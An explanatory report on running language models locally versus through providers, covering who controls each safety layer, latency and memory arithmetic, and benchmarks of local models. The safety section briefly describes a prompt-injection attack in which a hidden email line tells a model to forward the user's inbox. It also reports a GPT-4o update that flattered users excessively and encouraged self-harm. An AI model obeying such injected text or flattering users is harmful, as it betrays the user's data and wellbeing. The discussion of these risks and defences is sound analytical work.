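# Fast and locally run AI models: why they are chosen, and who controls their safety

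## Where a model can run, and which safety measures come with it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Most people use them over the internet. The model runs in a company's data centre, and the phone or laptop only shows the reply. But small models now run on the phone itself, hobbyists and companies download models to their own computers, and some firms install a vendor's model in their own server rooms. People usually choose these options for speed, privacy, reliability and control. Where a model runs also determines who can filter its output, who can see how people use it, and who can fix or withdraw it when it proves faulty.

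### One request, from keyboard to answer

When someone asks an email app to summarise a long message, the app assembles a prompt, the whole text the model will receive. The prompt contains the email, the request, and usually standing instructions from the app's developer, such as "answer in three sentences". Software splits this text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and sends them to wherever the model is running.

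The model that runs there is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from over 100 experts, describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training is the long and expensive process that sets them. The email app needs only inference, which is the use of a trained model to get an answer. The computer processes the prompt, calculates the next token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the summary is complete. Anyone who has the weights and a big enough computer can run the model without the company that trained it, and can also change the weights.

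The user experiences the process as latency, the delay between the request and its answer. Part of this delay is the time to first token, the wait before the first piece of the summary appears. During that wait, the request may have to cross a network, and the machine has to read the email. The rest of the delay depends on how quickly the later tokens follow.

How powerful a computer a model needs depends on the size of the model's file. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone may download. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion weights, which would fill about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. OpenAI reduced most of them to 4.25 bits each through quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model then runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many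 laptops have.

### Four arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, a company called the provider runs the model on infrastructure it controls, as Anthropic does with Claude. When a user asks an app to summarise an email, the email goes to a data centre and the summary comes back. Neither the user nor the app's developer ever holds the model's weights. The user reaches the model through an account, and the developer through an API, a channel that one program uses to send requests to another.

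A phone can also run the model itself. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, a language model of about 3 billion weights comes with the operating systems of iPhones, iPads and Macs. The email app can use this model without sending the message anywhere. The user owns the phone but has little say over the model, since Apple chose it, ships it and replaces it. Apple is the platform owner here, the company that controls the operating system or browser through which the model arrives.

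Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the user or the user's organisation controls. It usually starts with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. For example, a company can download gpt-oss from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, run it with a program such as Ollama or llama.cpp, and connect the email app to its own machine. OpenAI publishes guides for doing this. Open-weight models can also be used without self-hosting. Hugging Face runs gpt-oss on its own service too, and a customer who uses it there relies on a provider, though not the one that trained the model.

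Some organisations want a leading company's closed model, whose weights the maker keeps private, but cannot let their data leave their premises. Google sells them an installation of Gemini. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version that runs on hardware at the customer's site and keeps all data in the local network. Because this puts the weights on the customer's premises, Google protects them by running the model inside confidential virtual machines, whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read. Google Cloud also relies on remote attestation, a cryptographic check that the software inside is the approved version. Another version serves air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems.

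One app can combine these options. The framework described in *Foundation Models*, Apple's documentation for developers, would let the email app send a short message to the on-device model, a long one to Apple's servers or another company's, and a third to an open model that the developer has packaged for the phone. The summaries might look alike on the screen, but the safety measures behind them would differ.

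### The layers of safety

No single measure keeps a model's use safe, so companies combine several. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth. Apple compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where something harmful gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Some of these measures are in the model's weights, some are in the software around it, and some are in the provider's day-to-day operations.

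Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain wherever the model runs, even on a laptop with no internet connection. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. This behavior lasts unless someone retrains the model to remove it.

The developer's instructions are ordinary text that the app puts in front of each request, so they are part of the surrounding software. But the model's tendency to follow them comes from its weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over the developer's when they conflict, and the developer's over the user's. Text returned by a tool, such as a web search, ranks lowest. Apple also trained its model to prioritize instructions over prompts, but tells developers that careful instructions are "not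 bulletproof".

Input and output filters check the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. They may be simple lists of words or guard models, which are separate and usually smaller models that judge whether a text breaks a policy. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as guard models, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions to the prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing and there are some known ways around them. But a filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this trivial for anyone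 with access to the weights.

Monitoring examines use over time rather than single messages. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose requests look harmless individually but harmful together. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that app developers also give each user an identifier, so that the developers can trace who broke the rules. Because monitoring requires records, staff and some idea of who the customers are, it belongs to operations, as do suspending accounts and deciding whether to update or withdraw a model.

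Outsiders can't easily tell how much harm each layer stops. Anthropic lists its measures but gives no figures for their effect, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide differences in what developers disclose. It is easier to establish who controls each layer, and the table names the party that can change or remove it.

| Layer, and where it sits | Served by a provider | On-device, under a platform owner | Open-weight and self-hosted | Closed model at the customer's site |
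|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (weights) | Provider | Platform owner | Whoever runs the model | Vendor; customer only through fine-tuning that the vendor allows |
| Developer's instructions (surrounding software) | App developer; provider can add its own | App developer | Whoever runs the model | Customer |
| Input and output filters (surrounding software) | Provider; app developer can add more | Platform owner; app developer can add more and loosen some | Whoever runs the model | Vendor for those it supplies; customer for those it adds |
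| Monitoring of use (operations) | Provider, sometimes with the records in the customer's hands | App developer, within its own app | Whoever runs the model, if anyone does it | Mainly the customer |
| Suspension of accounts (operations) | Provider | App developer, for its own service | Whoever runs the model, for its own users | Vendor under the contract; customer for its own staff |
| Updates and withdrawal (operations) | Provider | Platform owner | Whoever runs the model; the maker can only offer a new version | Vendor issues them; customer installs them, unless the vendor operates the system |

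When a model is self-hosted, the party hosting it appears in every row of the table. Whether that party is a hospital with a security department or one person with a laptop, the weights come with refusal training but few other safety measures. OpenAI tells developers and businesses using gpt-oss that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections in its own products. It also acknowledges that it cannot add mitigations to the model or revoke access after release.

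When a closed model runs at the customer's site, much of the vendor's control depends on a contract. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require a customer that operates the system itself to install each new release within 30 days of notice and to limit access to the models to staff who need it. Google may suspend or end the use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules. However, Google cannot update a model or switch it off remotely across an air gap, so unless its own staff operate the system, it depends on the customer to comply. The sealed compartments in the connected version give the vendor firmer control than a contract does. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, promises that the compartments let a model's owner guard against tampering, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

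### Protecting the user, and protecting others from the user

"Safety" here covers two aims that can conflict. The first is to protect the person who uses the model, by keeping private data private, the service working and the answers right, and by preventing outsiders from taking over the model. The second is to protect everybody else from a user who wants help with a fraud or a weapon. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction between malfunctions and malicious use, although their 2026 edition, unlike the one before it, excludes privacy from its scope.

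Prompt injection is an attack on the user. Someone could send the user of the email app a message with a hidden line that tells the model to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction against the user's wishes, suspending the user's account would punish the victim. gpt-oss gives text from tools the lowest priority, and Apple warns developers never to put untrusted content in their instructions. Both measures help, but neither is a full defence. Bengio and colleagues gathered developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, and found that the success rate of such attacks, with ten attempts allowed, had fallen but was still relatively high. Running the model locally doesn't prevent the attack, because the hidden line arrives with the email.

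Monitoring for misuse can conflict with customers' control over their data. Starting with its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days, arguing that serious misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, which a system that discards each conversation at once cannot connect. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September 2026 the company announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's automated systems search for signs of misuse, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and the customer's staff review the warnings. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. The developer and the customer can therefore share control of a single safety measure.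 This design suits a customer such as a bank dealing with a stolen password or a rogue employee. It seems to offer less protection when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warnings go to that customer.

Self-hosting resolves the same conflict entirely in favour of privacy, because third parties see neither the users' sensitive data nor what the users do.

A provider's power to withdraw a model can protect users from a harmful version, but it can also take away a version they depend on for work, and sometimes the same user is affected both ways. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models, which had over 3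 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. Anyone with a copy on their own disk can keep using it indefinitely, but the copy also keeps its faults.

Filters that protect other people can still fail the user by blocking harmless content. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complained that the on-device filter had blocked the name of Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. Apple offers a more permissive setting, but the developer said it did not apply to the structured output the app needed.

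### Fast and local are separate choices

People often run a model locally for speed, but a local model can start answering sooner and still finish later. It avoids the trip over the network, which adds hundreds of milliseconds according to *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, a summary by an industry group, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, of a review by two engineers. But to produce each token, a machine generally has to read the model's weights from memory, and a phone's memory delivers 50 to 90 gigabytes a second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for a data-centre chip's. Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge* credits local processing with near-instant responses but also lists high latency among the obstacles to putting large models on small devices. Long outputs add to the wait. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average,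 which takes a long time on a laptop.

Fast models that do not run locally are just as common. Google runs its faster Flash models in its data centres, and in April 2026 Google Cloud offered them in preview for connected machines at customers' sites. The two settings use the same model line but differ in who controls updates and records. A small, fast model used through a provider still comes with the provider's filters and monitoring, which a large, slow model run at home lacks.

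Speed also affects which safety measures developers use, because every check takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's open-weight guard models for cases where latency matters less than the quality of the judgement. A developer who needs very fast responses has a reason to choose a cruder filter, or none, wherever the model runs.

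## How long an answer takes: the arithmetic of speed

The wait for a complete answer is the sum of four delays, for network travel, queueing behind other people's requests, reading the prompt and writing the answer:

*total delay = network travel + queueing + (prompt tokens ÷ reading speed) + (answer tokens ÷ writing speed)*

The time to first token, or start delay, is the time spent on network travel, queueing and reading the prompt. A model on the user's own phone needs no network and rarely has a queue, so its start delay is nearly all reading.

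Network travel time depends on where the user is and which company runs the server. *API de inferencia IA más rápida en 2026* (Blanco, 2026) cites an independent tracker that sent 1.19 million probes from three places in September and October 2026. Reaching OpenAI took 139 milliseconds from the central United States, 214 from Tokyo and 257 from São Paulo. Reaching Fireworks AI, a rival hosting service, took 28 milliseconds from the central United States and 19 from Tokyo. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's figure of hundreds of milliseconds therefore fits some routes but is far too high for others.

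Queueing is less predictable. Providers process many requests together to save money, so each request competes with the rest. In *DiSCo*, Sun, Wang and Lai (2025) timed four commercial services and found that the start delay of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.3 seconds to several seconds at busy times. On their own hardware, the delay depended on the prompt's length and hardly changed from one minute to the next for a given prompt. Over 1,000 requests, the correlation between prompt length and start delay was 0.84 for a Llama model on local hardware and close to zero for all four services.

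Reading speed varies widely between local machines. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, gave the same 258-token prompt to a model with 1.5 billion weights on several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro read about 600 tokens a second and began to answer after 0.47 seconds on average. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra took 91 seconds to begin, largely because the team had set the software to read in small pieces to keep the phone from overheating. *lm-Meter* (2025), which also took measurements on phones, found that reading is the main bottleneck there, whereas on data-centre chips it is usually writing.

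### Why memory limits writing speed

A model can read a whole prompt in parallel, because all the tokens are there from the start. Writing doesn't work that way, since each new token depends on the one before it. The processor therefore has to fetch every active weight from memory again for each token, only to use it for one multiplication and one addition. Processors do this arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the numbers, so they spend most of their time waiting. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, derive an upper limit from this:

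*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights × bytes per weight)*

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them per token. The rest still have to be in memory because the model may use them for the next token.

A model with 3 billion weights, about the size of Apple's, fills 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, lists the iPhone 17 Pro's memory bandwidth as up to 75.8 gigabytes a second. Dividing 75.8 by 1.5 gives a limit of about 50 tokens a second. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would fill 6 gigabytes and the limit would be about 13 tokens a second, so quantising it to 4 bits raises the limit as much as quadrupling the memory bandwidth would. The limit for the 4-bit version is over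 2,200 tokens a second on an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second.

Real machines run slower than the limit, and the gap is wider for fast ones. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), Chen timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA chips, serving one user at a time. With one of these models and about 2,000 tokens of context, the slower L4 chip reached 81% of its limit and the H100 only 27%. Part of the gap arises because the computer's ordinary processor has to start each small calculation on the graphics chip. This takes about as long on a fast chip as on a slow one, so it takes up a larger share of the fast chip's time. When Chen bundled the processor's instructions in advance, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%.

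Quantisation, too, speeds up generation only with suitable software. On the L4, going from 16 bits to 4 should have cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to about 16. One common method took 59 milliseconds, another 45, and a third 17.

Strictly, the limit applies to passes through the weights, and one pass can yield several tokens. In *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* (2026), Zhu, Chen and Iyengar describe how Google does this on phones. A small helper model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Without the helper, Google's Gemma 4 E2B generated 52 tokens a second on a Samsung S26 Ultra and 56 on an iPhone 17 Pro. With the helper, it ran up to 2.2 times as fast on the Samsung.

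Long conversations lower the maximum speed. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, and it has to read this cache along with its weights for every new token. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 128,000, which is more than the model's weights take up at 16 bits.

All of this assumes the model fits in memory. If it doesn't, the device has to read some of the weights from storage for every token, and *LazyWeights* (2026) shows that storage speed then determines how fast the model runs. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who builds models for phones, an app can rely on only about 2 gigabytes even on a phone with 8, because the system shuts down apps that use too much. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights fits in that space,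 but one with 7 billion doesn't.

### When a local model finishes first

A local model often starts sooner and writes more slowly, so at some answer length the two finish together. Each one's total delay is its start delay plus the number of answer tokens divided by its writing speed. Setting the local total below the cloud total and solving for the number of tokens gives the break-even length:

*local is faster if answer tokens < (cloud start delay − local start delay) ÷ (1/local speed − 1/cloud speed)*

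Suppose, for illustration, that the cloud model starts after 0.6 seconds and writes 150 tokens a second, while the phone starts after 0.3 seconds and writes 40. The cloud model starts 0.3 seconds later but gains about 0.018 seconds on the phone with every token, so it catches up after about 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. A 300-token summary would take 7.8 seconds on the phone and 2.6 in the cloud.

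The table changes one number in this example at a time. All the rows are illustrative.

| What changes | New value | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 16 tokens |
| Bad connection or long queue | Cloud starts after 3 seconds | 147 tokens |
| Longer prompt | Phone starts after 0.6 seconds | 0 tokens |
| Hot phone | Phone writes 24 tokens a second | 9 tokens |
| Slower cloud model | Cloud writes 53 tokens a second | 49 tokens |
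| Very fast cloud model | Cloud writes 750 tokens a second | 13 tokens |

On a bad connection, the phone is the better choice for an answer as long as a paragraph. A longer prompt favors the cloud. The iPhone 16 Pro can process a prompt of about 360 tokens, the length of a medium-sized email, in 0.6 seconds. With a longer prompt, the phone loses its head start and the cloud finishes first whatever the length of the answer, provided the cloud's start delay stays the same. Software can reduce the phone's delay by saving the cache between sessions, as Google's does, so that the phone doesn't have to reprocess an old conversation.

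A faster server makes little difference to the break-even length. Even an infinitely fast one would start 0.3 seconds after the phone, which would write 12 tokens in that time.

If the local model both starts sooner and writes faster, it finishes first however long the answer is. This can happen with current models. Gemma 4 E2B writes 56 tokens a second on an iPhone, slightly more than the 52.8 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at standard speed. But Opus 5 is far more capable, so the quicker answer would differ in quality.

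Finishing first also matters less when someone reads the answer as it appears. Sun and colleagues put most adults' reading speed at 4 to 5 tokens a second and listening speed at 3 to 4, so a phone that writes 40 tokens a second is already much faster than its user. Speed matters a great deal for text that nobody reads, such as the reasoning many models write before they answer. The phone in the example would take 25 seconds to write a thousand tokens of reasoning, while the cloud model would take under 7.

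Measurements support the warning that removing the network doesn't guarantee speed. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a decision-support app for psychiatrists that runs on the device to protect patients' data. A cloud version showed its first words sooner than the device did, after 2.5 to 3 seconds, but the timing was informal and the team did not record the hardware it used. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026), a server with a graphics chip took the least time per token, followed by an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer of the kind used in robots. A server's ordinary processor was slowest. An organisation that self-hosts on a server without a graphics chip may therefore get slower answers than it would from a small computer like the Jetson.

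### Heat and batteries

A phone slows down as it warms up, although the formula treats writing speed as constant. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write an 819-token essay 20 times, with a second's pause between essays. It peaked at 40 tokens a second, dropped to about 25 by the third essay, and ended at 24. A Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at around 10. A laptop with an NVIDIA graphics chip held 132 tokens a second throughout, but the 20 runs used 12% of its battery. The team tested one unit of each device with one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other phones.

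Benchmarks can hide the effect of heat on speed. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) gave its phones 200 seconds to cool between runs, which made the measurements consistent but unlike normal use. The paper suggests that apps switch to a smaller model when the phone gets too hot. The smaller model would have different refusal training, and the user probably wouldn't notice the change.

The iPhone's battery fell by 5% over the 20 essays, so a full charge would last for about 400. Larger models drain the battery much faster. Sun and colleagues cite a measurement in which an iPhone running a model with 7 billion weights lasted less than two hours. That drain is acceptable for an assistant that answers a few questions a day, but not for one that runs continuously in the background.

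### Fast answers from distant servers

Data centres can also raise the limit that memory sets on speed by keeping the weights on the same chip as the processor. Patel and Singh list 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory for Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate. Its bandwidth is 21 million gigabytes a second, over 6,000 times the H100's. Chips from another company, Groq, hold only 230 megabytes each, so a model has to be spread over many of them. One installation needed 576 chips, in about nine racks, to run a 70-billion-weight Llama model at about 300 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times an H100's speed.

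Leading companies now sell models on such hardware. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a smaller version of the company's coding model, running on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second. By August, high speed no longer required a smaller model. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026), Er of Cerebras reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, initially for selected customers. Er says this is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second respectively.

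Fast mode is a paid option that makes the same model write faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists speeds of up to 2.5 times the usual rate. For Claude Fable 5.2, it costs $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who reach the limit on fast requests return to standard speed until the limit resets, so a product that depends on the faster rate needs a plan for when it is unavailable.

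At 750 tokens a second, with the 0.6-second start from the earlier example, a 300-token summary would arrive after one second. The phone would take almost eight seconds. A user who mainly wants speed now has good reason to choose a provider for anything longer than a sentence or two.

### Which uses cannot wait for a server

Research offers few firm limits on how long people will wait for a language model. Sun and colleagues cite tens of milliseconds as ideal for interactive applications. OpenAI's 139 milliseconds of network travel and the iPhone's 0.47-second start both exceed that, yet people happily use chatbots that take seconds. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* considers anything under 10 seconds generally tolerable for a tool that a doctor consults during or after an appointment. *Separate Concerns* says people are less patient on phones. The limits below for typing, speech, robots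 and driving are therefore illustrative assumptions.

Typing suggestions have to arrive before the next keystroke. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at five characters a word, presses a key every 300 milliseconds. At the iPhone's measured speeds, a small model could read 50 tokens of recent text and suggest four more in under 200 milliseconds. For a user in São Paulo, reaching OpenAI alone would take 257 of the 300 milliseconds. The fastest route the tracker found from that city took 61 milliseconds, so a quick remote model could still respond in time.

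In a spoken conversation, the pause before the reply matters most, because all of these models write faster than people listen. If the assistant had to start within half a second, GPT-4o-mini's usual 0.3 seconds would be fast enough, and the iPhone's 0.47 seconds barely so. The several-second delays at busy times would leave the user wondering whether the assistant had heard. A voice assistant can therefore run on a server, but not one with an unpredictable queue.

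Robots can need new instructions many times a second. If each instruction takes seven tokens, an L4 inside the robot could write one in about 120 milliseconds at Chen's best measured speed, not counting the time to read the camera images. An H100 in a data centre could do it in about 80. Adding OpenAI's 139 milliseconds of network travel would make the H100 much slower than the L4, while adding Fireworks AI's 28 would leave it slightly faster. If the robot needed an instruction every 50 milliseconds, neither chip would be fast enough with a model of this size, and the designers would have to use a smaller model or have the model plan several moves at once.

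Driving depends on the worst delay rather than the usual one. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 4 metres in 139 milliseconds, and over 80 metres in 3 seconds. A system that decides when to brake cannot risk a 3-second queue, however rare, and the car may have no signal at all. Braking decisions therefore have to be made in the car, though it can safely ask a remote model about restaurants.

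### The time taken by safety checks

How much a guard model delays an answer depends on when it runs its check. Suppose the check takes 0.2 seconds and the cloud model from the earlier example is generating a 300-token answer. If the guard model checks the prompt before the main model starts, the first words appear after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.6. If it checks the prompt while the main model is processing it, the check finishes in time and the first words still appear after 0.6 seconds. Checking the finished answer causes the longest wait, because the app has to hold back every word until the check is complete, and the user sees nothing for 2.8 seconds.

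A filter can also check the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for Anthropic's models that judges the answer in batches of tokens, together with the question. The user can start reading almost immediately, but may see the beginning of an answer that the filter then cuts off.

Companies have published more about how much computing filters need than about how long they take. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first filters of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs and that the new ones add about 1%. Most of the saving comes from doing less work on harmless requests. In one version, a small model screened everything and passed only about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate one. The final version starts with a probe, a very simple calculation on numbers the main model has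 already produced while writing. In an earlier Anthropic post, filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost, while the best method that reused the main model's own calculations added only about the cost of running one of the model's many layers.

How many seconds these percentages add depends on the hardware. In a data centre, a filter can run on a separate chip at the same time as the main model, which costs money but adds no delay. On a phone, the two compete for the same memory, so extra computing usually means extra waiting. If a guard model took 0.3 seconds to read the prompt before the main model began, the phone in the example would lose its whole head start, and the break-even length would fall from 16 tokens to zero. Memory also limits the guard model's size. If an app has 2 gigabytes available and its main model takes up 1.5, the remaining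 half gigabyte can hold a guard model of at most 1 billion weights at 4 bits, with no room for either model's cache. A probe suits a phone much better, although whoever runs the model has to train the probe and needs access to the model's internal calculations.

When the deadline is tight, time spent on one step leaves less for the others. Under a half-second limit, a phone that starts writing after 0.3 seconds has 0.2 left, enough for 8 tokens. A check lasting 0.1 seconds cuts that to 4. Either way, the model has too little time to reason before answering. The developer can save time by dropping the check or by choosing a model half the size, which roughly doubles the maximum writing speed. Controlled experiments, discussed later, test how smaller models and shorter reasoning affect safety.

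Shared servers create a similar pressure, because a long answer delays the requests behind it. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) cites earlier work in which capping answer length substantially reduced queueing delays while affecting only a small fraction of answers. Unlike the owner of a phone, a provider can add more chips to keep both the reasoning and the checks.

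## What local models can do, and why people choose them: benchmarks and surveys

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million questions to more than 20 models and concluded that local models could answer 88.7% of them, though no single model that a person could install came close to that figure.

### A million single questions

The team, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, called a model local if it uses at most 20 billion weights per token, whatever its full size. This definition includes gpt-oss-120b, which needs a machine such as a Mac Studio with 128 gigabytes of memory. Most of the other models came from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0 families. The team ran them on the Mac, on workstation graphics cards and on data-centre chips, and recorded accuracy, time and power.

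Nearly half of the questions were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, nearly half were science and mathematics questions with known answers, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. Exam answers were graded by matching the chosen option, and a language model judged the rest. It checked science and mathematics answers against reference answers. Chat prompts rarely have one right answer, so the judge compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. A win or a tie counted as success.

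The chat test does not separate strong models well. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded on 81.9% of the chat prompts, while gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 89.2%. So a high score means that the judge found the replies acceptable, but it is weak evidence that a local model matches the best hosted ones.

### The best of twenty models

The 88.7% figure includes every question that at least one local model got right. To match it, a user would have to install all the models and know in advance which one to use for each question. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% correctly. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on many laptops, averaged 66.7% across the four sets of questions, and Qwen3-4B averaged just under 50%.

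Counting only the best of many answers inflates the result, especially on multiple-choice exams. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The effect is weaker with real models because they often make the same mistakes. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves use this effect to explain how their group of local models beat the best of three leading hosted models on three of the four sets.

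The paper also gives two figures for the share of science and mathematics questions that local models answer, 88.3% in the main analysis and 63.0% in a breakdown by subject. With the lower figure, local models would cover 80.7% of the chat and reasoning questions combined, which is the share the paper uses in a later simulation.

The success rate also varied by subject, from over 93% in creative fields to 60% in architecture and engineering. Phones did worse than the headline figure. On an iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits per weight answered 38% of a smaller set of questions and took 37 seconds per question, compared with 44.5% and 3.5 seconds on the Mac.

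### Accuracy and power over time

Local models have improved quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best local model of each year answered 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy divided by the power the chip draws rose 5.3-fold over the period, as accuracy tripled and power fell by roughly 40%. The hardware also changed, from a card with 24 gigabytes of memory to the Mac with 128, but the extra memory explains only part of the gain, since gpt-oss-20b would have fitted on the older card.

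Data-centre chips are still more energy-efficient. Running the same models, NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. Accuracy per joule counts all the energy used to produce an answer, so finishing sooner improves a chip's score. SambaNova's SN40L achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times the Mac's accuracy per joule.

These comparisons gave each chip one request at a time, which suits the Mac. When the B200 handled 64 requests together, as a busy server might, its accuracy per joule rose by a further factor of 11 to 20. Someone who runs a model at home to save energy would probably use less by sending their requests to a shared server running the same model.

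### What single questions leave out

Each of the million questions required one reply, but many people now use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

In a small check with 245 agent tasks, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5% of the tasks in a computer terminal on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100 chips, though the Mac was about 11 times slower. These results don't show how the model compares with the best hosted ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 87% on a later version of the terminal test in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap of some 50 points is only a rough guide, because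 the test versions and the software around the models differ.

In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, one user, Lasn (2026), tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory. All three handled nearly every request to call a tool or pull data out of a sentence. The smallest completed three of six agent tasks, or five when it reasoned first. But the largest did worse at writing functions when it reasoned, getting five out of ten working in 14 minutes, compared with all ten in 51 seconds without reasoning.

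*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running Qwen models on a workstation card at a small software company. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis does not trust the model to work unsupervised because it invents things and gets stuck in endless loops. Both faults show up most when Ellis compresses the model to fit a consumer card. A test with only one short reply would rarely reveal the loops.

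### Fitting a larger model into a phone

Apple's 2026 on-device models deal with limited memory in two ways. AFM 3 Core is small, with 3 billion weights, and dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, which at 4 bits each would fill 10 gigabytes, more than the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, which also holds photos and apps, and loads only part of it into memory.

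The difficulty is that flash is slow. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model chooses a new group of weights for every token, and the phone could not fetch them from flash fast enough. Apple's model makes the choice once per prompt instead:

1. A small block that is always in memory processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, the groups of weights that suit the request.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into memory, unless they are already there.
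3. They join a large set of shared experts that every request uses, and together they work like an ordinary small model.
4. During a long answer, the model occasionally selects again.

Apple sets a fixed number of active weights for each feature, from 1 billion for dictation up to 4 billion. Using fewer active weights lets the model generate text faster.

Hobbyists have similarly run large models on gaming PCs. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a Qwen model with 125 billion weights on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. This model does choose new experts for each token, ten out of 24,576. That works because the PC keeps all the experts in its ordinary memory and the most often used ones on the card. Strata's developer reports 50 to 90 tokens a second. Hackaday's writer found the model useful for spotting faulty code, but it gave confused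 answers about who had founded Hackaday.

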